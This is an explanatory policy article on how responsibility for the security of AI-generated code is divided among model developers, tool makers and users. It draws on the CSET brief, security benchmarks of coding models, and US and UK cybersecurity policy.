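# Who Is Responsible for the Security of AI-Generated Code: Model Developers or Users

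## What did the 2024 CSET brief say about who should secure AI-generated code?

The people who write and ship software have usually been responsible for finding its security flaws before attackers do. AI systems that write code complicate this arrangement. One company trains the model, another may build a coding product around it, and a programmer requests a program, receives a working one within minutes and puts it into service. Any of the three might have prevented a security flaw in that program, and it is not obvious which of them should be responsible for doing so.

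Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) wrote *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The brief combines a small experiment with a policy argument. They observed that the work of checking AI-written code falls mainly on the people who use the AI, and asked whether the companies that make the AI should do more of it.

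The answer depends on distinguishing four parties. The model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the AI model. The tool maker, such as Cursor, Replit or Lovable, builds a coding product on top of a model, its own or someone else's. The user, as Ji and colleagues use the term, is the programmer or organisation that has the AI write code and decides to put it into service, not the person who operates the finished software. The end customer relies on that software and may suffer from its flaws. If a firm has an AI write booking software and sells it to clinics, the firm is the user and the clinics are end customers. One company can fill several roles. Google and Meta, for example, have built private code models for their own employees, which makes each of them a developer, tool maker and user.

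Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) describe a similar division of responsibility in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. They distinguish the producers of AI models, the producers of systems that contain those models, and the organisations that acquire the systems. They expect the three to share the security work, and suggest that an acquirer reach an agreement on who does what.

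Security specialists also distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness is an underlying condition that can lead to trouble in many products, while a vulnerability is a specific, exploitable instance of it in one product. Suppose a program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a message and copies the message in without checking its length. A 300-byte message spills into neighbouring memory, where it can crash the program or, if an attacker has written it carefully, make the program run the attacker's instructions. Failing to stay inside a memory buffer is a weakness, listed as CWE-119 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public list of such error types. The same mistake in one version of one mail server, where an attacker can reach it, is a vulnerability and can receive its own CVE number in the public catalogue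 of vulnerabilities.

### The experiment

Ji and colleagues tested how often five AI models, as they stood in early 2024, write insecure code when the task gives them a good opportunity to. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The other three, Code Llama 7B, WizardCoder 7B and Mistral 7B, were much smaller models that the researchers could download and run themselves. ("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The brief puts GPT-3.5 at 175 billion and GPT-4 at an estimated trillion.) Each model received the same 67 requests for short programs in C, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer.

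The requests came from *LLMSecEval* (Tony, Mutas and colleagues, 2023), a set of 150 assembled for testing security. Tony and colleagues started with programs that earlier researchers had partly written, around 18 of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list, and that GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, had completed. They had another model describe each completed program in English, then edited the descriptions and removed any warning of a flaw. The results read like ordinary requests. One is for a function that copies bytes from one place to another, with a note that the buffer is "256 bytes long so there is plenty of room". The wording doesn't call for insecure code, but it makes the length check easy to forget.

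The CSET researchers checked the answers with ESBMC, an open-source program that looks for inputs that would make code break a safety rule, such as by reading past the end of an array, using an invalid memory address, dividing by zero or failing to release memory. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2023) had already used it this way on AI-written programs in *The FormAI Dataset*. ESBMC translates the code into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input triggers an error, rather than trying sample inputs one at a time. A solver then searches for a solution, and any it finds gives the programmer a concrete counterexample. Because loops can run for a very long time, ESBMC unrolls them only up to a set number of rounds. A pass is therefore good evidence of safety but not proof, since it shows only that there are no errors up to that bound, according to *Finding Software Vulnerabilities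 in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023).

About 48% of the snippets compiled but had a bug that ESBMC detected. About 30% compiled and passed. The rest, a little over a fifth, did not compile or could not be checked for another reason, such as an infinite loop. Of the snippets that ESBMC could judge, roughly three in five were buggy. Each model produced buggy code on at least 40% of the prompts. The most common bugs were invalid memory accesses, buffer overflows and memory leaks. Attackers can sometimes exploit the first two to run their own code.

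The models' results differed partly because of how they formatted and worded their responses. Mistral tended to return a single function where the checker needed a complete program, so some of its failures are weak evidence about security. When the researchers repeated the prompts that had produced uncompilable code, Mistral returned code that compiled for ten of its 22. Code Llama gave rambling responses, returned no usable code for five prompts, and had the lowest pass rate, 19%. GPT-3.5 had the most passes, ahead of the more capable GPT-4.

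Ji and colleagues call the 48% "a rough upper bound" on the insecure code that models produce with minimal intervention, for three reasons. They used the smallest version of each open model, well below what a software company would probably deploy. Their prompts targeted known trouble spots and did not represent a programmer's normal requests. Nobody reviewed or repaired the code before it went through the checker. Raconteur's *Are AI systems credible coders*, an article for business readers, repeats the "almost half" without any of these warnings.

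Even "upper bound" is a loose description, because part of the design lowers the figure. As the researchers used it, ESBMC looks for a limited set of errors, mostly in memory and arithmetic, so it would not flag a login check that lets everybody in. The experiment also didn't have programmers write the same 67 programs, so it cannot show whether the models did worse than people would have. It does support the more modest conclusion that anyone who accepted these models' code unread, on tasks of this kind, was taking a serious risk, which is probably enough for the policy argument.

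### Why developers put working code ahead of secure code

According to the brief, part of the problem is how the industry evaluates its models. The most prominent test at the time was HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems, each with unit tests that automatically check whether a function returns the right answer. A function can pass all of these tests and still handle an untested input dangerously. Popular leaderboards rank models by such scores, and a model's rank affects how often people download it. Developers therefore gain nothing in the rankings by making their models' code safer, and they drop if doing so reduces functionality.

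By 2024 there were tests of security, and Ji and colleagues mention two, CodeLMSec and Meta's CyberSecEval, but researchers had adopted them far less widely than the usual benchmarks. Meta's researchers had found that models with stronger coding abilities were more likely to suggest insecure code, which would mean that progress on the usual benchmarks can make generated code less secure. Ji and colleagues treat this as an open question. In their own experiment, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, which fits the idea, but 67 prompts are too few to settle it.

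Training data may also make generated code insecure. Models learn to program largely from public code repositories such as GitHub, which include code with known vulnerabilities. The brief cites work showing that flaws in the training data can reappear in a model's output. Outsiders can seldom tell how much this affects a given model because developers disclose little about which code they included or whether they tried to clean it.

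The gap between working and secure code has persisted in models released since 2024. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba report that six leading coding agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks.

### The argument about responsibility

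The passage on who should be responsible is only two paragraphs long. Ji and colleagues begin by noting that verification currently "falls mainly on the users". Checking code takes time, and people adopt AI coding tools to save time, so they expect users to differ in how much time they are willing to spend on it.

Users also differ in their resources. A large company already has code review and security testing, and can check AI-written code the same way it checks all its other code. A small business or lone programmer may lack the staff and money to do this, or may not think of it, and a tendency to trust what the AI produces makes them more likely to overlook it. Relying on users for security therefore protects people least when the user is least able to secure the code, and much of the harm falls on that user's customers.

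Leaving the checking of AI code to whoever prompts the model also conflicts with official policy. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the White House promised to shift the burden of security away from individuals and small organisations and towards the actors best placed to reduce risk.

This step is weaker than it looks because the meaning of "user" changes halfway through. The strategy's "end users" are mainly those who depend on technology, such as individuals, small businesses, local governments and infrastructure operators. The strategy places more responsibility on the companies that build and service that technology. A software firm that has an AI write its product is one of those companies, so on a plain reading the duty stays with the firm. The strategy best supports the argument when the user is someone like a shopkeeper building a stock-keeping tool with an AI, and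 supports it less as the user gets bigger and more expert.

If users should not be the ones mainly responsible, someone else has to be, and the authors turn to model developers before anyone else. They ask three things of them:

- remove known vulnerable code from the training data;
- test models on security benchmarks as well as functional ones;
- keep monitoring, during testing and evaluation, for insecure output that nobody foresaw.

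The 2024 CSET brief recommends that tool makers build in features that check the generated code and, where possible, suggest fixes. It also recommends that government bodies lead the discussion, naming NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These two agencies would extend the principles of Secure by Design to AI models. Secure by Design is a CISA initiative that asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security.

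Making developers responsible has the advantage of scale, although the brief does not spell this out. A user who catches a missing length check fixes one program, while a developer who trains a model to include such checks improves every program the model writes from then on. The brief does give a related reason, that insecure AI-written code ends up in public repositories, where developers collect it to train their next models. Individual users have little incentive to prevent this, since the harm falls on strangers years later.

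However, the brief acknowledges that a fix to a model may not work every time, because models produce their output probabilistically, and that researchers did not fully understand why models write insecure code. A model developer can make flaws rarer but, on this evidence, cannot promise that a particular program is free of them.

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* is unclear about how much of the burden should move away from users. Its summary says the burden "should not rest solely on individual users", but a later passage asks who, if not the users, "should be mainly responsible". A user could still do four-fifths of the work under the first statement but not under the second. The first is probably the intended meaning, since CSET's one-page summary, *Key Takeaways from “Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code”*, still lists users among the parties with a role to play. It also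 lists "organizations producing code at scale", many of which are themselves users in the brief's sense, so part of the proposed shift is from small users to large ones.

The milder reading also fits the brief's advice on ordinary practice, which is that all code should go through a security evaluation before it enters service, regardless of who or what wrote it. Booth and colleagues had started from the same assumption a few months earlier, and so drew no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code. Jessica Ji, the brief's lead author, later told Raconteur that "we don't have to reinvent the wheel for AI-generated code". This is reassuring for a company that already has a process for evaluating code. But the evaluation takes place at the user's end, because the user decides when the program goes live, and a small firm that couldn't check its code before still can't, unless the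 tool does it for them.

The brief also does not explain how to make the shift happen. It mentions guidelines and incentives in general terms, but proposes no liability rule or legal requirement that would oblige developers to clean their training data or tool makers to build in a scanner. It does not estimate what these measures would cost or how many flaws each would remove. This is the most serious omission for the argument, because a claim that the best-placed party should bear the duty requires some comparison of what each party can do. The experiment cannot provide that comparison because Ji and colleagues measured only what five models produced, without varying the training data, adding a checker to the tool or having a programmer review the results.

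## How much can model developers, tool makers and users each do to prevent insecure code?

The standard way in law and economics to make the comparison that the CSET brief leaves out is to identify the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The duty to prevent the harm should usually fall on that party. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea for accident law around 1970.

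In a hypothetical case, 10,000 teams each have the same model write one program, and the model puts a particular flaw into 2,000 of them (20%). A check costs each team $500 and always finds the flaw. The model's developer could instead spend $1 million on training that cuts the flaw rate to 4%.

| What happens | Flawed programs in service | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody does anything | 2,000 | $0 |
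| 60% of teams check | 800 | $3 million |
| The developer retrains the model and teams stop checking | 400 | $1 million |
| The developer retrains the model and 60% of teams still check | 160 | $4 million |

On these numbers the developer is the least-cost avoider. Retraining prevents 1,600 flaws at $625 each, while checking alone catches 1,200 at $2,500 each.

Teams can safely stop checking only if they know how reliable the model is. Suppose a flaw does $5,000 of damage on average. At a 20% flaw rate, a $500 check prevents $1,000 of expected damage and is worth doing. At 4%, it prevents only $200, which is less than the check costs. But a team looking at one working program can't tell which rate applies. If every team wrongly assumes that the developer has fixed the model, all 2,000 flawed programs go into service. If 60% keep checking to be safe, they keep spending the $3 million. A developer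 that improves its model without publishing a credible flaw rate therefore delivers only part of the possible saving.

### Which flaws each party can see

The example also assumes that the developer can lower the flaw rate, which is easier for some flaws than others. SQL injection is one of the easier ones. Many programs query their databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. The safe version passes the visitor's text separately, so the database treats it only as data. Both versions take a few lines, and the difference is visible in those lines, so a model can learn the safe pattern, a scanner can look for the unsafe one, and a programmer who knows about the problem can spot it.

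A firm that sells booking software to clinics might use an AI-generated function that fetches a patient's record by its number. The function may avoid SQL injection and pass all its tests, but to be secure it must also enforce the right rules about who may read which record, such as whether a receptionist may see the doctor's notes. The model developer cannot know these rules when it trains the model. A tool that reads the whole codebase may be able to infer them from how other functions handle permissions. If nobody has written the rules down, only the user can supply them, probably after asking the clinic.

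Flaws like this reach real software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, lists several in a program called OpenClaw. One version checked senders against a list of approved account IDs but also accepted a match with their display name, so an attacker could get in by using an approved ID as a display name. In another case, leaving the approved list empty let everybody through. To recognise either mistake, a reviewer has to know what the list was meant to do.

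### What model developers have achieved

Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, has published tests of AI-written code since July 2025. It gives models programming tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C# without mentioning security, then checks the code for four kinds of flaw. In July 2026, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average security pass rate at 56%, compared with 55% in the first report, although nearly all the code was syntactically correct. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. Veracode tested the models without the extra checks that a coding product may add, according to its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

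By the end of October, Veracode (2026) reported an average score of 62%, about six points higher than in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer and stronger models may account for part of the gain. Vonk also found that the October scores for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4%, and that Veracode does not explain the difference from its headline figure. The same calculation for July gives 49.3%, which would make the improvement about one point instead of six.

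The record is also doubtful. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Veracode used 80 tasks in 2025 and in July 2026, and on a test of that size one percentage point is less than one task.

The results by type of flaw are more useful for deciding who can do what:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 pass rate | October 2026 pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
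| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so other people's browsers run it as code. In log injection, an attacker adds false entries to a program's record of its own activity. Vonk explains that the same pattern nearly always fixes cross-site scripting, and modern web frameworks apply it by default, while preventing log injection means following the input through the whole application. The log injection score has hardly changed since Veracode began testing.

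Model developers have already done well on SQL injection, where the safe pattern is well known. The 18% for cross-site scripting is harder to excuse, since a model can use the safe pattern without knowing much about the application. Developers could probably do much more there. But better coding skill doesn't seem to make a model's code more secure. In Veracode's July results, models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did somewhat better, at 56% compared with 51% for others.

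Training aimed directly at security does more to prevent insecure code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-32B, on partly written programs in four languages, built around ten dangerous weaknesses. The researchers used a scanner called CodeQL to count the weaknesses in the models' ordinary output, then compared this with the results of three prompting methods and of fine-tuning (further training on secure code).

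Fine-tuning worked best, and the researchers reported an average advantage of about 80% over the best prompting method, though it needed more computing power. Every method could remove SQL injection completely. Poor input validation and missing rate limits (caps on how often someone may use a service) were harder to fix. This fits the distinction between visible and application-dependent flaws, because applications differ in what input is valid and how many requests are too many. Some repairs also created new weaknesses, often in the validation code the model had just added.

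The results support asking developers to fine-tune their models against common, recognisable flaws, but not telling users that the rest of the code is safe. Even the best agent in the Singapore and Alibaba benchmark wrote code that was working and secure on only about a quarter of tasks.

### What tool makers can add

A tool maker can improve the code without changing the model, by checking each program and sending it back for repair. Surikov (2026) tested this in *Securing AI-Generated Code* with four Claude models and 26 prompts from LLMSecEval, the collection the CSET researchers also used. One model wrote a Python program, and then two scanners and a second AI model looked for flaws. The first model used the findings and advice on fixing them to revise its code, and the scanners checked the new version.

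When given findings from both the scanners and the reviewing model, the models cut scanner warnings by between 29% and 69%. Haiku 4.5 had the worst first drafts, averaging 2.03 warnings per program, but its final versions averaged 0.62, fewer than the 0.82 in Opus 4.8's first drafts, which were the best. Veracode makes a similar claim for a mid-tier model combined with its scanner, though Vonk fairly describes this claim as partly a sales argument. Surikov's university project gives the general point some independent support.

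After this process, still only 65% to 75% of programs had no warnings, and 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of warning. The scanners helped guide the repairs and were also used to evaluate the results, so any flaws they cannot detect would not be counted.

*Broken by Default* (2026) used the mathematical solver Z3 to prove that flaws in AI-written code were exploitable. Six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of the proven vulnerabilities. The models did much better when asked to review their own code, identifying 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities (78.7%). Yet they had written vulnerable code 55.8% of the time by default, and explicitly asking for secure code lowered the vulnerability rate by only four percentage points.

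This suggests that a second look is more useful than a general instruction to be careful. A developer could train the model to take that look, or a tool maker could run the review automatically, so that it wouldn't depend on the user thinking of it. The main drawback is false alarms, because somebody has to sort through the reports. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor who helped design the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, said the tools had exceeded expectations at finding and patching complex flaws. But NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* reports that he also called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

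Companies have started to sell or give away such checks. In February 2026, Anthropic released a limited research preview of Claude Code Security, which scans a codebase and recommends fixes, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. The preview helps only organisations that get access and choose to use it. OpenAI's Aardvark and Google's CodeMender, both announced in October 2025, also began with restricted access, and people had to review the patches they proposed.

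That same month, GitHub made its Copilot coding agent run security checks by default. The agent scans its own changes for flaws, leaked passwords and vulnerable outside components before asking for human review, and customers don't need a separate security licence. Cisco's CodeGuard is a free set of security rules for coding assistants, which the company has given to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. Someone still has to add the rules to a project, and a model may not follow them. The shopkeeper building a stock-keeping tool may never have heard of any of these products, so a check that runs by default would help them far more than a better one they had to set up.

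The AI's attempts to improve security also need checking. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. The scanner Semgrep gave 853 warnings about newly introduced flaws, many of them concerning text-matching rules that an attacker could use to slow a program to a halt. That is a lot of warnings for changes related to security, though a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability.

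### What users can realistically check

Users know most about what the program is for, but they are not always good at judging its security. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) attributes it to the polish of AI code, which programmers review less closely than their own rough drafts. The Stanford experiment used an early assistant, so its results may not apply exactly to current tools. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite later work by Klemmer and others suggesting that even developers who review AI code may overestimate their ability to find its flaws.

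A user without security training gains little protection by choosing a different assistant. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for routine automation scripts that an office worker might want. Every script had exploitable vulnerabilities, and nine of the 17 types found appeared in code from all three assistants. The researchers used Claude Code to find the vulnerabilities, so the count depends partly on another AI's judgement.

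Professional teams have more expertise, but they also have more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that producing more code does not have to make it worse. It is weaker evidence about security, because a team usually reverses a change after noticing a problem, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

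Vonk argues that as models improve and familiar mistakes disappear, reviewers will pay less attention, even though the remaining flaws are the hardest to find. Vonk offers no experiment, but the evidence on automation bias makes the claim plausible. If Vonk is right, less careful checking would offset some of the benefit of the model developers' work.

### How many vulnerabilities come from AI-written code

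The same Georgia Tech laboratory has tried to count the flaws in AI-generated code that model developers, tool makers and users all failed to stop. Its tracker starts with a published vulnerability, finds the change that fixed it, and searches the code's history for the change that introduced it. If that earlier change carries the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag, AI models check whether it caused the vulnerability. The tracker's latest total is 78 vulnerabilities, covering May 2025 to 24 March 2026. It comes from 46,831 security advisories, of which only 24% had a fix to trace.

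*Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 article from Georgia Tech, reports an earlier total of 74 cases, of which 14 were critical and 25 were high severity. The laboratory found about 18 of them in the second half of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March.

These numbers are minimums, because many projects remove the signatures. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Georgia Tech researcher Hanqing Zhao estimated that the real total was five to ten times higher, or roughly 370 to 740 cases when the count stood at 74. The rise doesn't show that AI-written code is getting worse, because the researchers don't know how much AI-written code there was. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so buyers can't use the ranking of tools to decide which to avoid.

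Zhao's more important point for the question of responsibility is that millions of programmers use the same few models, so the same mistake can turn up in thousands of projects. An attacker who learns to find it in one can search for it in the others. This strengthens the case for fixing the model, although doing so would not repair programs already in use.

### Whether counting flaws is the right test

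All of this evidence rests on the assumption that code with fewer flaws is more secure. Aitel and Geer (2025) argue in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that AI is making this way of judging code obsolete. Both are veteran security specialists, and Aitel joined OpenAI in 2024.

Part of Aitel and Geer's argument depends on how common flaws are. Finding and fixing one flaw makes a real difference in a system that has six, but it is wasted effort in a system that has 6,000, because an attacker still has 5,999 left. Nobody knows which situation is typical. They acknowledge that the question may not matter if AI tools can eliminate whole classes of flaw.

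They also distinguish a hazard from a risk. A buffer overflow is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only if an attacker can reach it and exploit it reliably. A web server may contain a serious-looking flaw that no outside data can reach. A scanner that labels the code "vulnerable" doesn't account for this, and neither do most of the tests above. *Broken by Default* goes further than most by proving that flaws are exploitable, but a proof about a piece of code doesn't show whether the finished system exposes the flaw. That depends on how the software is set up and what it connects to, which again the user is likely to know best.

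In June 2025 Aitel and Geer thought that this kind of judgement was beyond AI. That view now looks outdated, partly because Cappos was surprised by how well the tools handle complex vulnerabilities. Their worry about autonomy has held up better. If coding agents decide what to build, what counts as a bug and how to fix it, people may no longer know why a piece of code exists, and it is difficult to review code against its author's intention when no person had one. Aitel and Geer also say that existing guidance, including NIST's framework for secure software development, assumes predictable human programmers and clear accountability.

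They propose replacing periodic audits with continuous monitoring, overseeing high-impact systems more strictly, and recording the models, prompts and datasets behind each piece of software. The record would help with the problem in the invented example. A team that knew which model had written its code, and had a trustworthy flaw rate for that model, could decide how much checking to do. Without the flaw rate, the team would know whose model it was using but not whether to rely on it.

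## Have governments moved the duty onto AI developers?

In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the White House wanted to shift responsibility to the organisations "most capable and best-positioned" to reduce risk for everyone. That principle could have led the US government to ask model developers to publish a flaw rate.

This is close to the least-cost avoider test, but not identical. Assigning the duty to the "most capable" party tends to put it on whoever has the most money and expertise. That would usually be OpenAI or Google rather than a ten-person software firm, even when the small firm could prevent the flaw by phoning the clinic and asking who may read which record.

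The administration hoped that Congress would eventually make software companies liable for insecure products. In the meantime it relied on persuasion.

### Secure by Design and AI

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 with a white paper called *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The campaign's three principles are that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about their failures and progress, and make security a job for senior management. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, compared the campaign to the fight for safer cars in the 1960s, when Ralph Nader and others showed that unsafe design, as well as bad driving, was killing people. She thought the software industry had likewise taught everyone to blame users, for example for not installing updates.

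The comparison with carmakers fits a company that sells finished software, but a model developer is more like a supplier that makes parts to order without seeing the car they will go into.

CISA applied the campaign to AI in August 2023. Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is just a type of software, so its makers should follow the same security practices as other software makers. They wanted programs that load AI models to block files carrying an attacker's code. They also wanted flaws in AI systems to receive CVE numbers, and software bills of materials (inventories of a product's components) to list models and their data. They also discussed attacks specific to AI, such as inputs designed to make a car's vision system misread the road.

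All of these measures protect the AI system itself. An attacker breaking into a coding assistant and stealing its customers' source code is the kind of failure that worried Lai and Spring. But an assistant that nobody has attacked can still write a booking program that shows every patient's record to every visitor. The assistant's developer could follow all of CISA's advice about AI without fixing that problem.

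NIST's guidance has a similar emphasis. In SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues add AI-specific tasks to the agency's general framework for secure software development. Most of these tasks concern building a model safely, for example by protecting its training data from tampering and its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. For AI-written code, Booth and colleagues rely on the usual checks before use, which leaves the checking to the user. The general framework, for which NIST published a draft update in December 2025, is also meant for organisations that produce software.

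The CSET paper's proposal to extend Secure by Design to AI models went further than it may appear, because CISA had already said that AI products must be secure but had not said the same of their output.

### Testing the pledge on AI-written code

In May 2024 CISA added a voluntary pledge to the campaign, and 68 companies signed at the launch. Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signers promise to work in good faith towards seven goals over the following year. The pledge covers software and cloud services for businesses, so the maker of a commercial coding assistant could sign it for that product. It doesn't mention AI, which leaves open what each goal would mean for the code that the assistant writes.

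| Pledge goal | Possible equivalent for AI-written code |
| --- | --- |
| More use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | The model offers it whenever it writes a login system |
| Fewer default passwords | The model gives each installation its own password instead of a shared one |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of a whole class | The developer trains the model to use safe patterns and publishes flaw rates |
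| Wider use of security patches | None for the developer, since a better model doesn't repair old code |
| A policy for receiving vulnerability reports | The developer accepts reports of flaws that the model writes repeatedly |
| Complete and timely CVE records | None that fits well |
| Better evidence of intrusions | The model builds security logs into the programs it writes |

The goal of reducing whole classes of vulnerability applies best to AI models. CISA's suggestions include always separating a visitor's text from a database query and adopting web frameworks that block cross-site scripting. A model can learn to do both. A signer needs to show measurable progress on only one class. Models still do badly on cross-site scripting in Veracode's tests. If a developer chose that class and published the flaw rate for each new model, users would have a better idea of how much checking the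 code needs.

CVE records are a much worse fit. If a model omits a length check in one of every five programs, there is no single product for a CVE record to list, and many of the affected programs are private and will never appear in a public catalogue. A tendency to make a certain error is more like a weakness than a vulnerability. A notice giving the model, the type of error and how often it occurs would be more useful than thousands of separate CVE entries, but companies that sign the pledge don't commit to publishing one.

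Patching fits tool makers better than model developers, because the company that trained the model usually doesn't know where the code ended up. CISA says cloud providers should install fixes themselves so that customers don't have to. A tool maker that also hosts the apps its users create could do something similar. When a new type of attack appears, it could scan those apps again and either repair them or warn their owners.

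Even if CISA's pledge fit AI developers perfectly, it would create only a weak duty, because it isn't legally binding and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether signers keep it.

### The American retreat

In the last days of the Biden administration, CISA and the FBI published the clearest US statement of what software makers should avoid. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) lists 13 practices that the agencies consider exceptionally risky, especially in software for critical infrastructure. They include three that a coding model can produce in a single answer: starting a new product in C or C++ when a memory-safe language would do, putting a user's input directly into an SQL query, and leaving passwords in source code.

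The guidance is voluntary and doesn't mention AI. But its advice on open-source components, which outsiders write and manufacturers adopt, suggests how the same officials might have treated AI-written code. They advise manufacturers to scan each component, monitor it for new flaws and fix exploitable ones at no cost to customers. If that reasoning extends to AI, a company that ships AI-written code is responsible for it, even if the company wrote none of it.

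The three senior advisers running Secure by Design soon left. Jack Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations in April 2025. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that industry executives had resisted CISA's original plan for the pledge, which had firmer commitments. In March 2025 the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the campaign. If companies objected to a voluntary pledge about passwords and patches, they would probably object more to one covering everything their models write.

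CISA didn't cancel the campaign. Its acting director, Bridget Bean, said in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. But a person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge without giving it enough resources.

The pledge, at least, is still active. It had more than 250 signers when Easterly described its progress and about 300 by the time of the resignations. CISA's website was still inviting companies to join in January 2026. Bright Defense, a security vendor, put the number at 367 that June in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) and suggested that buyers use the list when they vet suppliers. Buyers should be careful about this, because the list doesn't show whether a company has kept its promise.

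Federal purchasing rules had given the government a stronger way to influence software makers. From 2022, it required suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. Shortly before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have made suppliers send CISA evidence for these attestations. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to ask for attestations.

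This mattered for AI because the government is a large customer and could have asked the makers of coding tools for evidence too. It would first have had to change the attestations, which covered how a supplier developed its own software. As written, they would have had an AI company vouch for how it built its coding tool, but not for the code the tool wrote.

The White House made the change of direction official policy in March 2026 with *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). The strategy promises to cut compliance costs and "address liability", without explaining how. It also promises to protect AI data centres, infrastructure and models, and to use AI agents to defend networks. It does not mention Secure by Design or the security of AI-written code.

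Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) says each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. That is fair for areas such as protecting infrastructure and training security staff. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) finds that the new strategy drops the 2023 plans for more regulation and for shifting liability to software providers. The law firm's view is more convincing on the question of who is responsible, because those plans were the most likely to move any duty.

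CISA may also be less able to lead than it was in 2024. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), written for university technology staff, says the administration had not explained how the agency would do its tasks with its "current limited capacity".

Lord and Zabierek have continued the campaign outside government, launching a nonprofit in November 2026 to measure software security and press for better incentives. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that responsibility should rest with those best placed to prevent harm, "which means the makers of software". They discuss AI as a means of finding and exploiting old defects, but they don't say who counts as the maker when one company's model writes the program, another's tool tests it and a small firm sells it.

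### Britain asks developers, Canada asks users

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has come closest to the CSET paper's position. On 24 March 2026, its head, Richard Horne, told the RSA security conference in San Francisco that AI coding tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* also reports his view that replacing "consistently vulnerable" manually written software would be a huge opportunity.

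Horne, a senior official, was clearly talking about the code that models produce and about training, which only a developer can do. But developers can ignore his speech without breaking any rule. Horne also gave security professionals a share of the work. Security On Screen's *NCSC* reports that he said they had "both the opportunity and responsibility" to make AI coding a net gain for security.

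Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published a more practical list the same day. He wanted models to write hardened code by default and AI to review all code, including code written by humans. He wanted fixed rules to restrict what a program can do, even after an attacker has compromised it. For example, a rule might let a program contact only an approved list of web addresses, which an AI could keep up to date. He also wanted hosting platforms to limit the damage from bad code.

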